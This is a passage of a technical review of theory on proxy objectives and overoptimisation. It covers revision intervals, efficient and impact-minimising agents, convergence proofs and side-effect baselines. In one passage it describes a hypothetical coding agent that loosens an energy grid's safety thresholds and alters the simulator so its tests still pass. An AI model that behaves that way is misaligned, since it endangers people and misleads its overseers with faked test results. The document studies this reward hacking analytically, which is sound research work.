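The discussion so far covers where the agent ends up, not how soon it gets there. In the basic model, the agent may stay still for an arbitrarily long finite time before it moves. Neth still thinks it would be foolish to hope that the loss will come only after everyone is dead.

Whether true utility rises first is also left open. In the running example, the following initial states all have true utility 6, satisfy Actual Balance for proxy x and lead to the same final state. The paths are constructed for illustration.

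| Initial state (x, y) | Path | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | Moves resource from y to x | Rises to 6.64, then falls to 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | Spends the unused resource on x, then moves resource from y to x | Rises to 6.58, then falls to 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | Straight line to (4.25, 0) | Falls from the start |
| (4, 2) | Moves resource from y to x | Falls from the start |

From (2, 4) and (4, 2), the agent has no unused resource, so what happens first depends on sensitivity, which is how much true utility a unit of resource adds when spent on x or on y. At (2, 4) it adds more when spent on x, and at (4, 2) it adds more when spent on y. From (3, 3) the path also matters, because the agent may waste resource that it could have spent on x without lowering y. Neth calls a proxy locally valid if raising it also raises true utility near the current state, so a proxy can be valid near one state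 and harmful near another.

Even a long period of improvement offers little reassurance. On the path from (2, 4), true utility has returned to its initial level of 6 when the agent reaches (4, 2), and x has completed 89% of its total rise. Over the last 11%, the human loses 1.75 units of true utility, while anyone watching only the proxy would see only slower progress.

### Catastrophe from a poorly specified objective

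Marklund and colleagues derive a loss from conditions that have little in common with compactness or balance. In their model, an agent picks a policy, which together with the environment determines the probabilities of outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent competent enough to make both changes may cause a catastrophic blackout.

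As well as independent values and an agent that knows its environment, their main theorem assumes the following:

- The value of every outcome to the designer lies between −1 and 1, and all these values come from the same probability distribution.
- Knowing which outcomes the agent can bring about gives no information about how valuable they are.
- The proxy reflects the designer's values but contains no further information about the environment.

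Let w be the average true reward from maximising the best objective one could choose without any information, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. (Marklund and colleagues assume that the average is not negative.) Let v be the threshold for catastrophe, which lies between w and the expected reward of the best policy chosen without any information. Finally, let p be the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. To keep expected true reward at v or higher, the proxy must contain at least

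(1/p) · [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

bits of information about the designer's values.

For example, if v is 0.5, w is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the expression in square brackets is about 2.3 and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits (less than 300 kilobytes), which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent, because a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case most turn out to be unattainable. But the expression in brackets depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to write one down. For it to reach a terabyte with v at 0.5, w would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Safe outcomes might be that rare among raw sequences of observations, most of which are noise, but the theorem does not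 establish this.

These conditions avoid both of Neth's objections to compactness, because true reward is bounded and the theorem does not depend on how low an attribute can fall. The threshold also resembles the comparison in Actual Balance, because Marklund and colleagues interpret the threshold's upper limit as the value of the designer's situation before deployment. However, their result concerns only averages over possible values and environments, whereas Actual Balance, when it holds, implies a loss in the particular world the human is in.

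The two approaches also differ on which proxies are dangerous. A proxy that describes every attribute but one in enormous detail could contain more information than Marklund and colleagues require. Their theorem would then not imply a loss, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 would still imply that the missing attribute ends at its minimum. A crude proxy that includes every attribute is outside Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but it may well contain too few bits to meet Marklund and colleagues' requirement. Trade-offs cause the harm in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because good things compete for a limited resource, whereas Marklund and colleagues assume that attainability and value are unrelated.

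Marklund and colleagues also prove a result about early gains for an agent that starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from it. Optimisation pressure is the weight of the proxy relative to this penalty. Suppose there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that a few of the initial policies are better than the rest. Then for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy with at most that much information improves on the initial situation at some level of optimisation pressure.

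The proof uses a proxy made by multiplying the true reward by a small positive number and adding independent noise. As optimisation pressure increases from zero, expected true reward at first rises in proportion to how much the initial policies differ in true value. A little optimisation therefore helps even with a very noisy proxy, while too much can be catastrophic. But the noise in this proxy has no systematic direction, unlike the error of a proxy that always ignores beauty. In the running example, an agent that starts at (4, 2) and maximises x does harm from the first step, however gently it optimises.

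Both results also assume that the designer specifies the objective once, before the agent learns about the environment. Marklund and colleagues expect that a designer could do better by updating the proxy while the agent acts, since feedback on the agent's actual behaviour reduces how much the designer must specify in advance. They leave the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe to future work.

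## Replacing the proxy at regular intervals

Designers usually watch what a system does and adjust its objective accordingly. One NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, who otherwise rejected its set-up, thought interactive updates were closer to how people build agents than a single fixed choice of objective. Whether such updates help in the model depends on whether the agent wastes resources, how fast it changes the world and how long the human waits between revisions.

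### One cycle of the protocol

Let δ be the revision interval, the time the agent runs between two revisions. The human chooses a first proxy at time zero and can revise it at times δ, 2δ, 3δ and so on. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's protocol, each cycle has three steps:

1. The human looks at the whole path of the state so far. They then keep the current proxy, replace it or send the signal OFF.
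2. If the signal is OFF, the state stops changing. Otherwise the agent picks a path along which the proxy value increases where possible and, in the long run, approaches its highest feasible value. If the human has kept the proxy, the agent continues on its existing path.
3. The agent follows this path for a time δ, and the next cycle begins.

A replacement can include different attributes or weight the same ones differently, but every proxy is limited to J_max attributes, a fixed number smaller than L. Revisions carry no penalty, and the human sees the state without error. The agent chooses its path as though the current proxy were permanent, so it neither prepares for the next revision nor tries to influence it.

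### What a worst-case agent can do

The power to revise the proxy does not by itself guarantee the human any gain in true utility. By Proposition 3, the largest gain the human can be sure of, whatever path the agent takes, is zero, which the human obtains by sending OFF immediately.

The proof uses an agent that raises one proxy attribute at a small rate ε and lowers an unmentioned attribute at the large rate 1/ε. The proxy value increases, as the model requires, but however short the revision interval is, true utility falls if ε is small enough. In the recommender example, this agent would ruin content diversity while barely increasing revenue. The reviewer who found Theorem 2 close to a restatement of its own condition similarly remarked that an agent that can move arbitrarily far in one step is basically the same as one without any interaction.

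However, the proof ignores the attributes' lower bounds, which can matter. Suppose that neither attribute in the running example can fall below zero. From (3, 3), where true utility is 6, the proposition still holds. The agent can drop whichever attribute the human leaves out of the proxy to zero almost at once, and from then on no sequence of proxies is certain to bring true utility above 4.25. From (2, 2), the proposition fails, because even a fixed proxy x eventually brings a small gain. Like the loss theorem, Proposition 3 holds only if some attribute left out of the proxy can fall far enough.

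### An agent that wastes nothing

The worst-case agent does its damage by destroying resources, which is a different problem from having an incomplete objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell separate the two problems by assuming that the agent is efficient.

They call a state s efficiently reachable from the initial state s(0) if it is feasible and no other feasible state s′ meets both of these conditions:

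- The proxy value of s′ is at least as high as that of s.
- Every attribute is at least as close to its initial value in s′ as in s, and at least one attribute is strictly closer.

An efficient agent moves only through states that are efficiently reachable from the state in which it received its current proxy. It may lower attributes that the proxy leaves out as a side effect of raising the proxy, but it does not lower them "purposelessly", the term used in *Avoiding the Midas Touch*.

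Suppose the running example starts at (1, 4.17), where x uses 2 units of the resource and y uses 18. The proxy is x, and true utility is 5.17. Raising x to 3 takes 8 units, which leaves 12 for y, so y can stay as high as 3.58. True utility is then 6.58. The state (3, 0) is also feasible and has the same proxy value, but its true utility is only 3. An efficient agent never chooses (3, 0), because it moves y further from its initial value than necessary.

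Efficiency also requires an agent starting at (3, 3) to spend the 4 spare units of resource on x before it lowers y, so the agent cannot take the straight path to the corner.

An efficient agent can still do a lot of harm. From (4, 2), it will give up 2 units of beauty for 0.25 units of happiness, because it cannot gain that much happiness by giving up less. Efficiency does let the human predict the effect of a proxy, because an efficient agent moves resource into the attributes that the proxy includes and takes it from either the unspent reserve or other attributes.

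### Putting the most sensitive attributes in the proxy

If the agent moves resources into the proxy attributes, the human should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy. Theorem 3 shows that this works near the current state.

The theorem assumes that the J attributes in the proxy are strictly more sensitive at s(0) than all the others. The proxy is true utility with the other attributes frozen at their current values. Under these conditions, s(0) has a neighbourhood in which every efficiently reachable state with a higher proxy value also has higher true utility.

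In the running example at (1, 4.17), freezing y gives the proxy x + 4.17, which ranks states the same way as x alone. Freezing matters more when attributes interact. If a department cares more about the number of papers when they are original, a proxy that freezes originality at this year's level will overvalue extra papers once originality has dropped. The human then has to update the proxy even if its attributes stay the same.

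### Why the theorem holds

The proof compares a gain that grows in proportion to the agent's step with an error that grows with the square of the step.

Let σ_i be the sensitivity of attribute i in the initial state. Let r_i be the change in attribute i multiplied by ∂C/∂s_i, the resource that an additional unit of the attribute initially requires. Then r_i is approximately the amount of resource the agent has moved into attribute i, and is negative if the agent has moved resource out. The change in true utility is approximately the sum of σ_i r_i over all attributes.

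Let h be the largest change in any attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that U and C have continuous second derivatives. Near the initial state, the errors in these approximations are therefore at most A_C h² for the constraint and A_U h² for true utility, where A_C and A_U are constants. Suppose for now that no proxy attribute falls.

1. No unmentioned attribute rises. If one did, returning it to its initial value would free resource without lowering the proxy, so the state would not be efficiently reachable.
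2. The total resource in use does not fall. If it did, some attribute must have fallen, and the agent could have kept that attribute slightly higher without lowering the proxy.
3. So if the agent moves a total of R into the proxy attributes, it takes at most R + A_C h² out of the unmentioned ones.
4. Each unit moved in adds at least σ_J, the lowest sensitivity among the proxy attributes. Each unit moved out removes at most σ_(J+1), the highest sensitivity among the others.

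Let g be the gap σ_J − σ_(J+1). (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write δ for a quantity of this kind as well as for the revision interval, although the two are unrelated.) The change in true utility is then at least

gR − A h², where A = σ_(J+1) A_C + A_U.

R grows at least in proportion to the step when the step is small. If c is the smallest amount of resource that a unit of any attribute initially requires, R is at least c h − A_C h². Substituting this into the previous expression shows that true utility rises whenever

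h < c g / (A + A_C g).

When the gap is small, the largest step this formula allows is roughly proportional to it. The human can therefore let the agent move far while the attributes in the proxy matter much more than the rest, but only a short way once the two groups matter almost equally.

The reviewer quoted above compared Theorem 3 to a step of gradient descent that uses only the k largest components of the gradient. The comparison is apt because small enough steps of that kind always bring improvement. But someone running gradient descent chooses the exact direction of each step, whereas the human here chooses only which attributes should receive resources, and the agent decides which other attributes to take them from.

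### When a proxy attribute falls

The published proof contains a step that is valid only if every proxy attribute rises or stays the same. The step replaces the sensitivity of each proxy attribute with a lower number, which understates the gain from attributes that rise but also the loss from those that fall. When the proxy has two or more attributes, an efficient agent may well lower one to raise another.

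The theorem still holds because an efficient agent makes such a trade only if it raises the proxy. Suppose the falling attribute were more sensitive than the rising one in the new state. The agent could then undo a little of the trade, which would raise the proxy and bring both attributes closer to their initial values, so the new state would not be efficiently reachable.

When U is additively separable, this observation leads to a more useful version of the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume here that U is concave and C is convex (roughly, that returns diminish and costs rise). The theorem then covers any efficiently reachable state that has a higher proxy value and in which the proxy attributes are still more sensitive than all the others.

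Every attribute that has risen is then at least as sensitive as every attribute that has fallen. Let m be a number between the sensitivities of the two groups. By concavity, moving back to the initial state would change true utility by at most the sum of sensitivity times resource moved, with both measured at the new state. This sum is at most m times the total resource moved, which is zero or less by convexity and because resource use has not fallen. So returning to the initial state cannot raise true utility, and must lower it if any unmentioned attribute has fallen. If none has fallen, true utility has risen by exactly as much as the proxy.

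This argument has no quadratic error term. Under these assumptions, the safe region includes every efficiently reachable state in which the same attributes still matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe their theorem's neighbourhood in similar terms, but only as an intuition.

When the proxy has a single attribute, that attribute must rise for the proxy to rise, so the original proof works unchanged and requires neither concavity nor compactness. The local guarantee therefore covers the bounded sigmoid utility that Neth uses against the loss theorem, because the sigmoid scales the sensitivities of x and y by the same factor and preserves their order.

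### How much room the human has

In the running example, the safe step can be calculated exactly. U and C are symmetric in x and y, so swapping the two values changes neither U nor C. An agent that starts at (1, 4.17) and maximises x therefore returns to its initial true utility when it reaches (4.17, 1). In general, if no resource is unspent, the human can let x rise by up to y − x before true utility falls below its level at the start of the interval.

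In the last column of the table, the agent need not be efficient. If it wastes a fraction w of the resource it takes from y, a small transfer still raises true utility as long as (1 − w) times the sensitivity of x exceeds the sensitivity of y.

| State at the revision | Sensitivity of x | Sensitivity of y | Gap | Largest safe rise in x | Tolerable waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4.17) | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 3.17 | 89% |
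| (2, 4) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 75% |
| (3, 3.58) | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 33% |
| (3.30, 3.34) | 0.146 | 0.142 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 3% |

Near the balanced state, the safe rise is about ten times the gap, consistent with the general result that the safe rise shrinks in proportion to the gap. The tolerance for waste also shrinks. Even a very wasteful agent helps at (1, 4.17), but at (3, 3.58) an agent that wastes half of what it takes from beauty does harm from the first step. The assumption of efficiency therefore matters a great deal near balance, though little when the world is badly unbalanced.

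### Speed and the revision interval

Theorem 3 limits how far the state may move, but the human controls only how long the agent runs. Proposition 4 relates distance to running time. If the agent's speed never exceeds v, the state moves by at most vδ during one interval. If every state within that distance lies in the safe neighbourhood from Theorem 3, any increase in the proxy during the interval also leaves true utility higher than it was at the start. At the next revision, the human recalculates the sensitivities and repeats the procedure.

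The condition is vδ ≤ r, where r is the radius of the safe neighbourhood, so an agent that works twice as fast needs revisions twice as often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell interpret this as requiring that the agent not change the world too quickly relative to the time people take to react.

The safe radius shrinks as the gap closes, but the protocol keeps the interval fixed. Unless the agent also slows down, the human eventually reaches a revision where one more interval would be too long. The human then has to send OFF, even though a shorter run would still help.

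The speed limit must also apply to the whole state, not just the proxy. Suppose the agent can raise x by at most 2 in one interval. The first interval takes it from (1, 4.17) to (3, 3.58), and true utility rises from 5.17 to 6.58. In the second interval it can reach the corner, (4.25, 0), where true utility is 4.25. This move raises x by only 1.25 but lowers y by 3.58. If the state could travel no farther in the second interval than in the first, the agent would stop near (4.05, 1.78), and true utility would fall only to about 5.8.

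### The effect of shorter intervals

Each run in the next table starts from (1, 4.17) with proxy x, and the runs differ in how much x can rise in one interval. The human sends OFF at the first revision where another full interval would exceed the safe rise. The last column gives the result if the human instead lets the agent continue with x for one more interval.

| Rise in x per interval | Intervals before OFF | True utility at OFF | True utility one interval later |
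|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.58 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.62 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 6.64 | 6.64 |

With steps of 0.5, true utility at successive revisions is 5.60, 6.00, 6.34, 6.58 and 6.62. In the fifth interval the agent passes the balanced state and ends at (3.5, 3.12). Beauty is now the more sensitive attribute, but it is better to stop than to replace the proxy with y, because y can safely rise by only 0.38 and a full step of 0.5 would lower true utility to 6.57.

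A human who stops at the right revision gains little from very short intervals. True utility is almost flat near its maximum, so the loss from stopping slightly too early or too late shrinks roughly with the square of the step. Going from steps of 0.5 to steps of 0.1 takes 18 more intervals and adds only 0.02 to true utility. Short intervals mainly help by limiting the damage from a mistake, as the last column shows. With steps of 2, a human who lets the agent run for one interval too many loses more than they had gained.

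The last column also applies to a simpler strategy that Neth discusses. The human optimises the best proxy they can think of, stops when true utility starts to fall, then looks for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not how sensitive each attribute is. Neth acknowledges that this does not guarantee an improvement, since true utility may fall immediately. If the human can intervene only at revisions, they also stop an interval late. After the first step of 2, true utility has risen, so the human continues, and by the next revision it has fallen to 4.25.

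Stopping late can do harm in this model even though the agent can move resource back again. Flo, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even when moves are reversible. In the running example, suppose that the human always chooses the more sensitive attribute but ignores the limit on the step, and that the agent raises this attribute by 2 in each interval if it can. From (4.25, 0), the human chooses y and the agent moves to (4, 2). Because y is still the more sensitive attribute, the human keeps it and the agent moves to (2, 4). The human then switches to x, and the agent returns to (4, 2). From then on, the agent alternates between these two states, and true utility is 6 at every revision, even though the agent passes through the best state in the middle of each interval.

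### When replacing the proxy helps

In the running example, the human achieves nearly everything by stopping at the right time and never needs to replace x. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results show that interaction is sufficient to prevent overoptimisation, not that it is necessary. The example supports this objection, because a timer set in advance would work just as well if the human knew the agent's speed. The published abstract claims only that some interactivity is desirable.

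Replacement becomes useful when there are more attributes. In an example constructed for illustration, true utility is the sum of four attributes. An attribute at level s uses 2^s of the 24 available units of a resource. True utility is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the product of the four resource shares, and an attribute is more sensitive to changes in its share when that share is smaller. All four attributes are well above their lower bounds, and the proxy can include at most two of them.

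Suppose the shares are 2, 4, 6 and 12, which give a true utility of 9.17. The human puts the first two attributes in the proxy. An efficient agent might then move 2 units from the fourth attribute to the second, so that the shares become 2, 6, 6 and 10 and true utility rises to 9.49. The second and third attributes now tie. If the human kept the same proxy, the agent could move a unit from the third attribute to the second, which would raise the proxy but lower true utility to 9.45.

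The human should therefore replace the proxy with one that includes only the first attribute. Its share is much smaller than the others', so a small transfer into it from any other attribute increases true utility. If the agent took the resource from the second attribute until both had a share of 4, the human could then include both in the proxy again.

A tie in sensitivity between the last attribute in the proxy and the first one outside it need not end the process, because the human can shorten the proxy's list of attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the guarantee holds as long as the J_max + 1 most sensitive attributes are not all equally sensitive. The human can then end the list at a gap in sensitivity among them, although the size of that gap still limits the length of the step.

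### Ending short of the best state

When the J_max + 1 most sensitive attributes tie, the guarantee can stop applying before true utility reaches its maximum. This causes no loss in the running example, because there are only two attributes and the state is the best one once they tie with no unspent resource. More generally, if the proxy may include all attributes but one, a tie among the top J_max + 1 is a tie among all of them. No feasible state is then better, provided that U is concave, C is convex and there is no unspent resource.

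The process can end too early if the proxy includes fewer attributes. Suppose there are three attributes, with the same costs and 24 units of resource as in the previous example, and the proxy includes only one of them. The process can end with shares of 6, 6 and 12, which give a true utility of 8.75, although equal shares of 8 would give 9. At those unequal shares, the first two attributes are equally sensitive, and each is twice as sensitive as the third.

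The human wants the agent to take resource from the third attribute. But if the human puts the first attribute in the proxy, an efficient agent may take the resource from the second instead, since either move raises the proxy without wasting anything. Moving half a unit from the second to the first lowers true utility by 0.01, whereas moving it from the third would raise true utility by 0.05. If the human puts the second attribute in the proxy, the agent may likewise take the resource from the first. Putting the third in the proxy would not help, because it already has too much.

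The human may still decide that the gamble is worthwhile, because the possible loss is a fifth of the possible gain and they can check after a short interval where the agent took the resource from. But they have no guarantee, because the agent could keep moving resource back and forth between the first two attributes.

The shortfall can also be much larger. If the shares are 2, 2 and 20, true utility is 6.32, and the best possible value is still 9. The two most sensitive attributes already tie, so the theorem provides no safe proxy even for the first interval, although almost any transfer from the third attribute would raise true utility.

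However, the human should not always send OFF when there is a tie. At (2, 2) in the running example, x and y are equally sensitive, but an efficient agent with proxy x must use the remaining resource first, so true utility rises until the agent reaches (4, 2). Theorem 3 does not cover this case because it requires a strict order of sensitivities at the start.

The guarantee also does not include a minimum gain. Proposition 4 sets an upper limit on the agent's speed but no lower one, so an agent might improve the world only very slightly in each interval. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their results up to this point do not address how much utility the agent generates. They need a further restriction on the agent to guarantee that the process reaches the best state, because an efficient agent can still take resources from any attribute outside the proxy.

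## Revising the proxy while other attributes are held fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider requiring the agent to leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy does not mention, which they call impact minimisation. With a suitable proxy, this restriction prevents overoptimisation, and combined with regular revision it is supposed to lead to the best feasible state.

### Gains on the proxy as gains in true utility

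The proxy is again true utility with the unmentioned attributes frozen at their initial values. Proposition 2 is that proxy utility equals true utility in any state where those attributes still have their initial values. This follows from substituting the initial values into U. As long as those attributes stay fixed, every gain in proxy utility is therefore an equal gain in true utility, however far the agent optimises. The result does not require compactness or diminishing returns.

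One NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper called this result more a definition than a theorem. That is fair, since the result follows almost entirely from the restriction on the agent. The rest depends on the proxy's weights, as an example constructed for illustration shows. True utility is U = x + y + z, a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y + 2^z is at most 24, and the lower bounds are too low to matter. The terms 2^x, 2^y and 2^z are the attributes' resource shares. They start at (2, 4, 18), where true utility is 7.17. Equal shares of 8 give the highest feasible true utility, 9.

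With y fixed and the proxy x + z, the agent divides 20 units equally between x and z. The shares (x, y, z) become (10, 4, 10), and true utility rises to 8.64. Even with y fixed, a bad trade between x and z can lower true utility. If the human used 19x + z instead, the shares would become (19, 4, 1), and true utility would fall to 6.25.

Even with the right weights, the agent does not reach the best state, because the amount of resource in a frozen attribute cannot change. With the proxy x + z, the share of y stays at 4. With x + y, the agent can only reach (3, 3, 18), where true utility is 7.34. With x alone, it cannot change the state, because the initial state has no unspent resource.

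### Trading between the most and the least sensitive attribute

Revision removes this limit by changing which attributes are frozen. In Proposition 5, the human puts the most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy at each revision and freezes the others at their current values. According to the proposition, this process converges to the best feasible state, or to a set of such states if there are several.

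Under the local guarantee for efficient agents, the proxy contains only attributes that should gain resource. When the other attributes are held fixed, it must also contain the attribute that should lose some, because the agent can take resource only from attributes in the proxy. In the example, an attribute is more sensitive when its share is smaller, so the agent equalises the smallest and largest shares in each round. The table assumes that each round runs until the proxy reaches its maximum. If attributes tie, the human may choose either.

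| Round | Attributes in the proxy | Shares of x, y and z afterwards | True utility | Shortfall from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (2, 4, 18) | 7.170 | 1.830 |
| 1 | x and z | (10, 4, 10) | 8.644 | 0.356 |
| 2 | x and y | (7, 7, 10) | 8.937 | 0.063 |
| 3 | y and z | (7, 8.5, 8.5) | 8.982 | 0.018 |
| 4 | x and y | (7.75, 7.75, 8.5) | 8.996 | 0.004 |
| 5 | y and z | (7.75, 8.125, 8.125) | 8.999 | 0.001 |

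The share of x first overshoots its best level and then falls back, but true utility rises in every round.

When the other attributes are held fixed, a proxy with two attributes is enough to raise true utility, however many attributes the human cares about. Suppose the human cares about four attributes, with the same kind of costs as before and shares of (4, 4, 4, 12). If the proxy can include only two of them, the local guarantee for efficient agents does not apply, because the three most sensitive attributes tie. But if the human puts the first and fourth attributes in the proxy and holds the other two fixed, the shares become (8, 4, 4, 8) and true utility rises from 9.58 to 10.

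Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that this scheme needs the assumptions of both the impact-minimising agent and the efficient one, but their proof uses only those of the impact-minimising agent. Efficiency isn't needed because an agent that wastes a proxy attribute lowers its own proxy value, and it isn't allowed to change the other attributes. The scheme doesn't need a speed limit either, because Proposition 2 holds at any distance from the initial state, so a fast agent is an advantage.

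### The proof and the shapes of U and C

In the proof, true utility converges to some limit because it never falls and cannot exceed its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then argue that a state s* with this limiting utility must have no unspent resource and equal sensitivities for all attributes, because otherwise another round from s* would raise true utility above the limit.

The second part shows that such a state is the best one. Let α be the common sensitivity, and let s′ be any other feasible state. Since C(s*) is zero and C is convex,

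0 ≥ C(s′) − C(s*) ≥ Σ (s′_i − s*_i) ∂C/∂s_i,

with the derivatives taken at s*. Since U is concave and ∂U/∂s_i = α ∂C/∂s_i,

U(s′) − U(s*) ≤ Σ (s′_i − s*_i) ∂U/∂s_i = α Σ (s′_i − s*_i) ∂C/∂s_i ≤ 0.

So no feasible state is better than s*. (The published version mixes up the derivatives of U and C in these lines, but *Avoiding the Midas Touch* has them in the right places.) The argument doesn't require additive separability, so attributes may interact.

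Concavity and convexity rule out states where sensitivities are equal but the division of resources is bad. Suppose U is x² + y² + z², C is x + y + z − 24 and no attribute can be negative. At (8, 8, 8) all three sensitivities are 16, but true utility is 192, the lowest of any state that uses the whole resource, compared with 576 at (24, 0, 0).

Neth extends the compactness objection to this result, but it seems weaker here than against the loss theorem. True utility never falls during the process, so the relevant set needs to be compact only at the initial level of utility. The second part of the proof also works for any smooth function with positive derivatives that ranks states in the same order as a concave one, such as the sigmoid of x + y.

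### Whether the process really converges

The first part of the proof has a gap. Monotone convergence shows that true utility approaches some limit, but not that this limit is the highest feasible value. The argument relies on what another round would achieve from s*, although the process may only approach s* and never start a round there. The same difficulty arises in a related problem, the training of support vector machines. Some programs train these classifiers by adjusting two variables at a time, and Lin points out in *Linear Convergence of a Decomposition Method for Support Vector Machines* that strict improvement in every round may not imply convergence to an optimum.

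The process in Proposition 5 can stall. In a constructed example with the same U and C as in the table, the shares start at (4, 4, 16), where true utility is 8. The human puts x and z in the proxy, and by the next revision the agent has moved only half a unit of resource from z to x. Now y is the most sensitive attribute, so the human replaces x with y. The agent raises the share of y to 4.75, above x's 4.5, and the human switches back. If the two shares keep overtaking each other, at 4.875, 4.9375 and so on, both approach 5 and the share of z approaches 14. True utility rises in every round but never exceeds 8.45.

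This agent follows the model's rules, which require it to approach the highest proxy value only in the long run, and it can start on a new, slow path each time the human changes the proxy. Proposition 5 therefore needs a further condition, for example that the agent obtains at least half of the available gain on each proxy before the human replaces it. The human can meet this condition by waiting, since an agent that keeps the same proxy must eventually obtain half of the gain.

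With this condition, the proof works as long as the lower bounds do not bind. The total gain is bounded, so the gains per round shrink to zero, and so does the gain available from each chosen pair. By compactness, a subsequence of the states converges to some state s*. Since there are only finitely many pairs, the human chooses at least one of them infinitely often along this subsequence. In the limit, no trade between that pair's two attributes helps, so their sensitivities are equal. These are also the highest and lowest sensitivities, so all sensitivities are equal at s*. All resources are spent at s*, because spending any remainder would raise the proxy.

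Convergence can also be fast. In *Analyzing and Improving Greedy 2-Coordinate Updates for Equality-Constrained Optimization via Steepest Descent*, Ramesh, Mishkin and colleagues (2023) study how to minimise a smooth function of several variables whose sum is fixed. Their rule changes the two variables with the largest and the smallest partial derivative. This is the rule in Proposition 5 when attributes are measured by their resource shares. They prove that the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round if the function is steep enough away from its minimum and the steps have a suitable size, as they do when each step goes to the best point for the chosen pair. The factor does not depend directly on the number of variables, while the known guarantee for randomly chosen pairs gets much weaker as that number grows.

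In the table, the shortfall falls to roughly a quarter of its previous value in each of the last rounds. Lin constructs a three-variable problem in which the error falls to exactly a quarter each time.

### Attributes at their lower bounds

The proof also leaves out the lower bounds, which can cause the rule to get stuck. Suppose U is still x + y + z, a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y + 2^(z+4) is at most 24, and no attribute can be negative. Attribute z then uses at least 16 units of the resource. If the shares are (2, 6, 16), x is the most sensitive attribute and z the least. The human puts these two in the proxy, but the agent cannot lower z, so nothing changes and the human makes the same choice at every later revision. True utility stays at 3.58, although moving two units of the resource from y to x would raise it to 4. That state is optimal even though its sensitivities are unequal,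 so equal sensitivities no longer identify the optimum.

The obvious remedy is to choose the least sensitive attribute among those that can still fall. Ramesh and colleagues discuss the equivalent rule in software for support vector machines, and show that progress in one round can be arbitrarily small if the chosen variable is just above its bound. Small steps need not prevent convergence. Lin cites an earlier proof for the quadratic functions in this software: if each round finds the best point for its pair, any state the process keeps returning close to is optimal. Choosing the pair that allows the largest improvement would guarantee reasonable progress in every round, but the human would have to compare many more pairs.

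### The growing tree

Another NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that holding an attribute fixed can be harmful in a world that changes by itself. If the environment contains a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy, the agent has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. The reviewer concluded that the approach suits only environments where the agent causes all change, and did not think the authors' reply addressed this.

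Proposition 2 still holds in this case, but it compares the outcome with the initial state, not with what would have happened without the agent. Suppose true utility is a sum, the tree's growth would have added 1 to it, and the agent gains 0.4 on the proxy while keeping the tree short. True utility is then 0.4 higher than at the start, but 0.6 lower than if the human had never used the agent.

Requiring only that unmentioned attributes do not fall below their initial values would not protect the tree. In the model, lowering an attribute frees resources, so an agent that maximises the proxy would cut the tree back to its initial height and use the freed resources elsewhere.

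A better floor for each unmentioned attribute is the level it would have reached without the agent. If the proxy is true utility U calculated with the unmentioned attributes at those levels, U is at least as high as the proxy, because U strictly increases with each attribute and no unmentioned attribute can fall below its floor. So if the proxy exceeds the utility of the world without the agent, the human is better off with the agent. Setting these floors requires working out what would have happened without the agent.

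### Baselines and impact measures

Research on side effects in reinforcement learning treats this problem as a choice of baseline, the reference state for measuring the agent's effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, had already described the incentive behind the tree example, calling it interference. They attribute it to a poor choice of baseline or deviation measure.

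*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) compares two common baselines. The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. It gives the agent no reason to prevent natural changes, such as a tree growing, but it can lead to offsetting, where the agent undoes the results of its task after collecting the reward. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would result if the agent did nothing from the previous step onwards, which removes the incentive to offset. Neither baseline always represents safe behaviour. For a moving vehicle, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default than doing nothing, but they note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

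*Low impact agency* (2023), a review, discusses a third baseline, in which the agent takes no action from now on. This baseline is meant to avoid both interference and offsetting, but it requires predicting far enough ahead to include delayed effects. If the prediction window is limited, offsetting can return within it, and later effects go unnoticed.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) offers the most direct reply to the tree objection. Its method gives the agent an extra reward for preserving its ability to carry out possible future tasks, without creating an incentive to interfere. The paper leaves random environments to later work. Such an agent would have no reason to cut the tree just to keep its height constant. But it may still change unmentioned attributes as long as the future tasks remain possible, so a gain on the proxy need not be an equal gain in true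 utility. Proposition 5 would then lose the step that makes true utility rise in every round.

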